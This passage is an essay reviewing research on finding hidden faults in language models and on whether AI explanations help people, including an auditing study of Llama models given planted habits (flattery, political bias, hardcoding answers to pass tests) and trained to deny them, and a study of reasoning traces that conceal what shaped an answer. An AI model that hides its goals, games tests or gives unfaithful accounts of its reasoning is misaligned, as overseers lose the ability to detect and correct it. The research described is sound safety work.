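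Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could start afresh as often as they liked. They planted 14 habits in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Some copies learned the habit from example conversations and others from invented documents about it. They then trained every copy not to admit its habit, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This made 56 models in four equal groups. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

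| Available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 35.5% |
| Questioning, and many passages of plain text that the model continues | 58.0% |
| Questioning, and many messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Questioning, and many answers whose opening words are supplied | 51.6% |
| Questioning, and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
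| Questioning, and answers with internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, and they beat ordinary questioning by 16 to 22 points. The five tools that read or changed internal activity were much less useful. On models that had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, those five raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the matching models trained on conversations, the rate rose from 33.5% to 34.4%. With the stronger training against disclosure, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the two groups. The average gain across all four groups is almost zero. The honesty tool is much of the reason, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have. The other four tools raised the success rate by about three points on average.

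Part of the problem was that the investigator used its tools poorly. One planted habit was to cheat on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only gives the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It also underused the input-output tools. It never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so the tool was no better than ordinary questioning until a second AI generated the passages automatically. A more capable investigator might get more out of the internals, and perhaps out of the other tools too.

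Access to the internals did help in some cases. With ordinary questioning, the investigator exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 when sparse autoencoder features about governance and regulation suggested what to ask, but in 15 when it supplied the opening words of many of the model's answers, which doesn't require the internals. On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and strongly trained against disclosure, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary questioning by more than 2.1 points.

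### What the training data contributed

How well the input-output tools worked depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the habit. Text continuation exposed 87% and 83% of habits in the two groups trained on documents, probably because a model trained on documents about its own habit tends to produce similar text when it continues plain text. Messages that models wrote in the user's place were revealing for a similar reason. The model that praised Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training conversations. The investigator followed this clue and found the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model, whereas none of the tools for examining internal activity helped.

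So these tools partly recovered the training data from the outputs. Someone who had the data would probably have found most of these habits faster by reading it. But training data does not always show what a model has learned from it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the trained model and its training data to make a small addition to the weights that causes the model to describe its hidden behaviour. This worked for all seven behaviours they planted. In some cases the model had become harmful much more broadly than someone who had read only the data would have expected.

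Shenoy and colleagues built a similar addition that does not need the new model's training data. They planted behaviours in about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B and trained a single addition to make each copy describe its own. When it was attached to the AuditBench models, 59% of runs succeeded, compared with 53% for the next-best tool at the time. Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected an error in the training data of some of their models, and the best input-output tool now reaches 58%, so the lead may be much smaller. Kutsyk and Zieliński also found that this addition missed some of their seven behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead.

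Both methods require access to the weights, but not an understanding of what they do. They describe behaviour, but don't necessarily identify its cause. With the addition by Shenoy and colleagues, the answers from the replica of Marks's model revealed 16 of 52 biases, compared with two for the unaltered model. The answers never included the aim that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from the reward model. A user with the list could watch for those 16 faults, but one who knew the aim could look up other biases of reward models and predict faults that nobody had seen yet.

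Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, while a fault that arises gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely. Both kinds of tool could therefore have lower success rates on natural faults.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The sparse autoencoder did poorly in both contests, although many researchers had hoped it would make networks readable. It describes a network's activity **h**, a list of *N* numbers, as a sum of features:

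**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*_M**d**_M.

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activity, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. There are more features than numbers in the list (*M* > *N*). In a common version, training chooses the patterns to minimise

|**h** − Σ *fᵢ***d**ᵢ|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*,

where the first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. People or other AI models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Nothing in the formula favours features that the network uses to reach its answer. This fits a result in *Pando*, where autoencoder features were no better than chance at telling the facts a model relied on from those it ignored.

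In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, recognising harmful requests to a chat model. They trained detectors on one set of requests and tested them on another set in which the requests were disguised differently. They expected detectors based on the autoencoder to do well on the new set, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental cues.

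Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which uses all the activity without labeling what any part of it represents, was almost perfect on both sets. A detector that used one autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself, so the autoencoder seems to have discarded information that mattered. The team decided to give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders.

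Smith and colleagues found one good use for readable features. The features helped them quickly see that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences because the probe might otherwise have learned to detect brackets. This is the chest-drain problem again, and here the features helped the team find the shortcut before it did any harm. The researchers think they could have found it by simpler means given more time. Still, the result suggests that readable features are better for deciding what to investigate than for making the final decision.

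### The case for interpretability as evaluation

Two papers from May 2026 defend a larger role for interpretability. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests detect failures but cannot explain where they come from or suggest a principled repair. They want researchers to judge explanations by whether they lead to decisions people would not otherwise have made, and to compare the results with those of simpler methods. This standard is demanding, and they acknowledge that the successes they list are a small fraction of the field's work.

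Some of their best examples rank training data by its influence on a prediction, an approach that Adebayo and colleagues also tested. In 2017, researchers used such rankings to find wrongly labelled examples and improve a model's accuracy. More recently, others used them to discard harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. These are real repairs, and the calculation uses the model's internals, but the engineer learns which examples did the damage, not which steps in the network produce the error. Removing examples and retraining would give the same information, but would take far too long for a large dataset.

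Repairs inside the network have a weaker record. Orgad and colleagues hope for "surgical" changes that correct one behaviour and leave the rest alone, but they say these are not yet fully practical. They also cite a comparison in which rewording the instructions or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Lee and colleagues describe engineers who used autoencoder features to influence how a model handles regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Smith and colleagues counted work like this among the few successes with a proper comparison, but they considered the setting niche and the concept unusually easy for an autoencoder to capture.

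Orgad and colleagues also doubt that testing outputs alone can rule out a hidden fault. They are right that a failed search of the outputs proves little, as the rule of three shows for rare failures. With current tools, the same is true of a failed search of the internals. In AuditBench's hardest group, the investigators missed the planted fault in nearly four out of five runs.

Lee and colleagues give an example of how interpretability could detect faulty reasoning behind correct answers, using programs that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers hid one of the two sentences and found that many of these programs still did well on popular tests, so the programs must have relied on accidental cues in the wording. Researchers reduced the problem by changing the training examples or method. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this took a lot of trial and error, and argue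 that a reliable look inside the programs could have found the cues sooner. That may be true, but input-output testing did find the fault in this example.

They also hope that researchers will learn to study a model's activity on ordinary inputs and predict which other inputs would make it fail. *Pando* tested a simple version of this, since its investigators had to predict decisions they had not seen. Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent spend about a day trying to improve on the relevance scores. It tried 78 variations, many of them using autoencoder features and other internal signals, and raised prediction accuracy by one or two points.

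## Experiments on people who see an AI's explanation

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis has a few minutes to accept or reject it, while people who audit a model for a planted fault can question it for hours. Many developers hope that showing an explanation with the answer will help with the doctor's decision, since a wrong answer might come with a visibly bad explanation. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, and explanations have mostly helped less than their designers hoped.

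### Doctors who received biased advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised experiment with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians assessed two patients on their own and six with an AI's predictions. For three of those six patients, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three they came from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray.

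The table adds the published changes in accuracy to the starting level.

| Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations therefore did not undo the harm, although these results don't rule out that they removed more than half of it.

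A hospital usually doesn't know whether its model is biased. On these figures, unexplained advice would lower accuracy overall if more than about 20% of it came from a biased model, compared with about 33% for explained advice. This favours the explanations, but the underlying differences are small enough to be due to chance. The small effect of highlighting is also unsurprising, since the doctor still has to guess what the network detected in the marked area.

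### Explanations that make advice more persuasive

An AI can also state its confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adding an explanation helps people more than showing the confidence alone. Its 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

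On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw why the AI chose its answer reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, explaining the AI's answer instead raised people's accuracy on its mistakes by about five points, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes themselves.

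Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that argued for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with doubtful advice, but their final answers were not significantly better. To benefit from rejecting bad advice, they also had to find the right answer. Explanations that a researcher had written for the reviews did no better than the automatic ones.

Earlier experiments had often found that explanations help, and the same paper suggests why. In the earlier studies it reviews, the AI was usually much better than the people it advised. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Suppose an AI chooses between two answers and is right 87% of the time, and a person accepts 70% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The person is then right in

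0.87 × 0.7 + 0.13 × 0.3 = 65%

of cases. If a persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90%, the person is right in 80% of cases, despite now accepting 90% of the wrong answers instead of 70%. With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanation would gain nothing. An experiment that only compares people who have an explained AI with people who have no AI therefore can't show that explanations help anyone notice errors.

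### Explanations across hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The researchers measured each difference as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Neither the AI's explanations nor its stated confidence significantly changed either difference, and the researchers suggest that the field pay less attention to both.

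The experiments differed in many other ways, so explanations might still help in particular settings. Vaccaro and colleagues expect an explanation's effect to depend on things like the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI that AI agents found and read. The overall pattern is much the same as in their earlier analysis, but explanations are now associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This comparison is exploratory and doesn't show that the explanations caused the gains. Gains were also larger where the AI was better than the person, which is where people can improve just by being persuaded to follow the AI. They don't report a similar link between explanations and the person and AI together doing better than either alone.

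### Where a system fails and why it fails

A user can learn how often a system errs, where it errs or why it errs. For the network that recognised collapsed lungs by their chest drains, the error rate is a single figure for all patients. The network misses more collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, and the reason is that it detects the drain. Knowing where it fails is enough for a doctor to decide which X-rays to check again. The reason implies further errors that nobody has counted yet, perhaps including false alarms when some other tube looks like a drain.

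Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn where an AI fails when they don't know how it works. Their participants played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A player who accepted Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead press a button to get the correct verdict but earn nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and didn't expect players to learn it, so a high score depended on learning when Marvin erred.

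In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and finally realised that colour didn't matter. Players scored higher when a single rule, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when there were two rules. Their results could differ even when Marvin's overall accuracy was the same.

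Players learned almost nothing when Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and about half of their decisions remained wrong. They also had less to gain from learning the rule in that version. Even a player who knew it would have earned an average of only one cent, instead of four, for each accepted object that didn't fit the rule. The results may overstate how well people learn, because the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players.

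The players did well without being told why Marvin had trouble with small circles. But they could see size and shape, whereas a doctor may be unable to see the cue that causes an X-ray network's errors. A description of when a system fails also has to be specific, unlike the warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times".

### Telling people where the AI fails

Players of the Marvin game had to discover the rule through costly mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, instead told people where an AI fails. They describe explainable AI as an attempt to show why a system gave an output, while their notes describe what the system tends to do. In their experiment, 225 people sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images by landscape, or birds by species.

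Each person judged 30 items. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. A third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers and a note whenever an item belonged to a difficult group. A note might read that the AI was only 20% accurate on items of this type.

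The notes helped most with two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, but people who also saw the notes did not. Across all the birds, people with the AI and the notes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% for people alone and 73% for the AI alone.

For hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference in the difficult groups. Without the AI, people were right only 55% of the time, so many of them had no better answer even when they knew the AI was unreliable. But there were only two possible answers, so in the group where the AI was right 20% of the time, always choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. For satellite images, people were about 90% accurate without the AI and noticed most of its mistakes without any notes.

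Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent effect on the ordinary items, where people with notes tended to rely more on the AI. This was sensible because the AI was 95% accurate on those items. Overall, people with notes were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without notes. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the notes.

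The woodpecker result shows that a description of failures can help a user reject a particular kind of wrong answer, which people often expect an explanation to do. Nobody needed to know why the AI confused the birds, and there was no underlying reason to discover, because the researchers had decided which answers would be wrong.

One participant without notes went further and remarked that the AI got the main kind of bird right but might get the subtype wrong. This covers both difficult groups, the two wrens and the two woodpeckers. It also suggests caution with any other pair of similar species, which the notes did not. The remark is still far from a mechanism, but it applies to cases that nobody has tested, which is what people usually want a mechanism for.

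### Telling people why it might fail

*The role of trust in automation reliance* reports older experiments in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased both trust and reliance, even when they weren't warranted.

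This is a problem for the view that reasons make users more careful. Perhaps a reason makes errors look like understandable exceptions. That helps if the user would otherwise abandon a good aid after one mistake, but it does harm if the aid is poor. The user still needs the error rate to know which case applies.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* similarly concludes that people need to study an AI's behaviour as well as understand the technology. In its study, people who won more often with an AI partner also estimated its abilities more accurately. Accurate estimates may help people win, or better players may also be better at judging an AI.

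### The reasoning that language models write

Language models can write out the steps that supposedly led to an answer, which seems more useful to a reader than highlighted words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked without AI, and the rest received GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

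Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for how often the radiologists followed the model's advice only partly support this. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation given with the advice was correct.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
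| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted most of the wrong diagnoses when they saw the ranked list, and far fewer when they saw the reasoning. Compared with a diagnosis alone, the reasoning mainly led them to follow correct advice more often, and they rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without it. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 91% of cases if the reasoning was correct and 94% if it was faulty, so they probably weren't checking the steps closely.

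GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, which accounts for some of the benefit. Among cases where its correctness didn't depend on the format, the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness across all cases still favoured the reasoning, so it's unclear whether the reasoning helped beyond making GPT-4 right more often. Since GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, they would have gained from following it more often even if they had learned nothing about its mistakes.

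Other experiments distinguish more clearly between persuading people and helping them detect errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not check a model's solution. Seeing the model's written reasoning, or explanations it produced afterwards, made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Only "dual" explanations, which presumably present both sides, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This result is more encouraging than that of Bansal and colleagues, who tried arguing for the opposite answer. Doing so changed how often people agreed with the AI but not how often they were right.

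An AI's arguments can persuade people even on subjects they know well. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by a language model raised some ratings and lowered others, and could make people more favourable to implausible answers.

A clearer layout doesn't necessarily help either. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems into self-contained steps with links between them. Eighty people each checked four solutions, two of which were wrong. Those who saw the new format found it more useful and easier to use than ordinary written reasoning. They judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the others; guessing would give 50%. That difference could be due to chance,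 but there was no visible improvement in accuracy to match the higher ratings. Of the 37 people with the new format, 13 recognised at least one of the two mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. The new format was about three times as long, which may have made checking harder.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) found a similar gap between what people like and what helps them. The formats people preferred could lead them to see errors in correct reasoning, or to trust the reasoning highly and have little wish to check it. Developers who choose a format by user preference may therefore choose one that doesn't help users.

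Some cues do help people decide when to rely on an AI's answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Links to sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. These are input-output checks, because a reader can follow a link or notice a contradiction without knowing the model's internals.

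Written reasoning is also an unreliable account of what caused an answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' reasoning to make them omit something they normally included in over 99% of answers. With the hints, the Qwen models included it in fewer than 15%. The hints changed the answers, but the models did not report their influence. A user who asked why something was missing could easily have received a plausible but false reply.

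### Explaining one answer and explaining a fault

Defenders of explanation can reply that most of these experiments tested something much weaker than a sound account of a fault. Bansal and colleagues used "local" explanations, which each cover a single recommendation. The highlighted X-rays and GPT-4's reasoning also covered one patient at a time. None of these explanations described an error that recurs, unlike Coe's analysis of the Pentium, which singled out divisors just below 3.

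Some of the explanations could not have revealed a fault in the AI, because they had no connection with how it reached its answers. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, drawing partly on a test-preparation book. The poor results show that people are easily persuaded by a good argument for a wrong answer. They don't show whether people could use a correct account of why the AI fails.

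The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that such an account would help the person who makes the decision. In the camouflage experiments, learning a general reason for an aid's errors made people trust the aid too much. A doctor who learns that a network detects drains still has to work out that patients without drains need a second look. Telling the doctor that directly would be simpler. Moler and his colleagues spared Pentium owners this step by building the test for dangerous divisors into the software. The reason for errors may therefore be most useful to the people who write the warnings, especially when they have to anticipate failures that no test has covered.

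An experiment could test whether users benefit from an explanation of an AI's errors in addition to a description of them. One group would receive notes like Cabrera's about an AI that really does confuse certain wrens and woodpeckers, and another would receive the same notes with a correct explanation of the confusion. Both groups would then judge the AI's answers on pairs of species that the notes didn't mention. If the explanation helps, the second group should catch more of the new errors without rejecting more correct answers.
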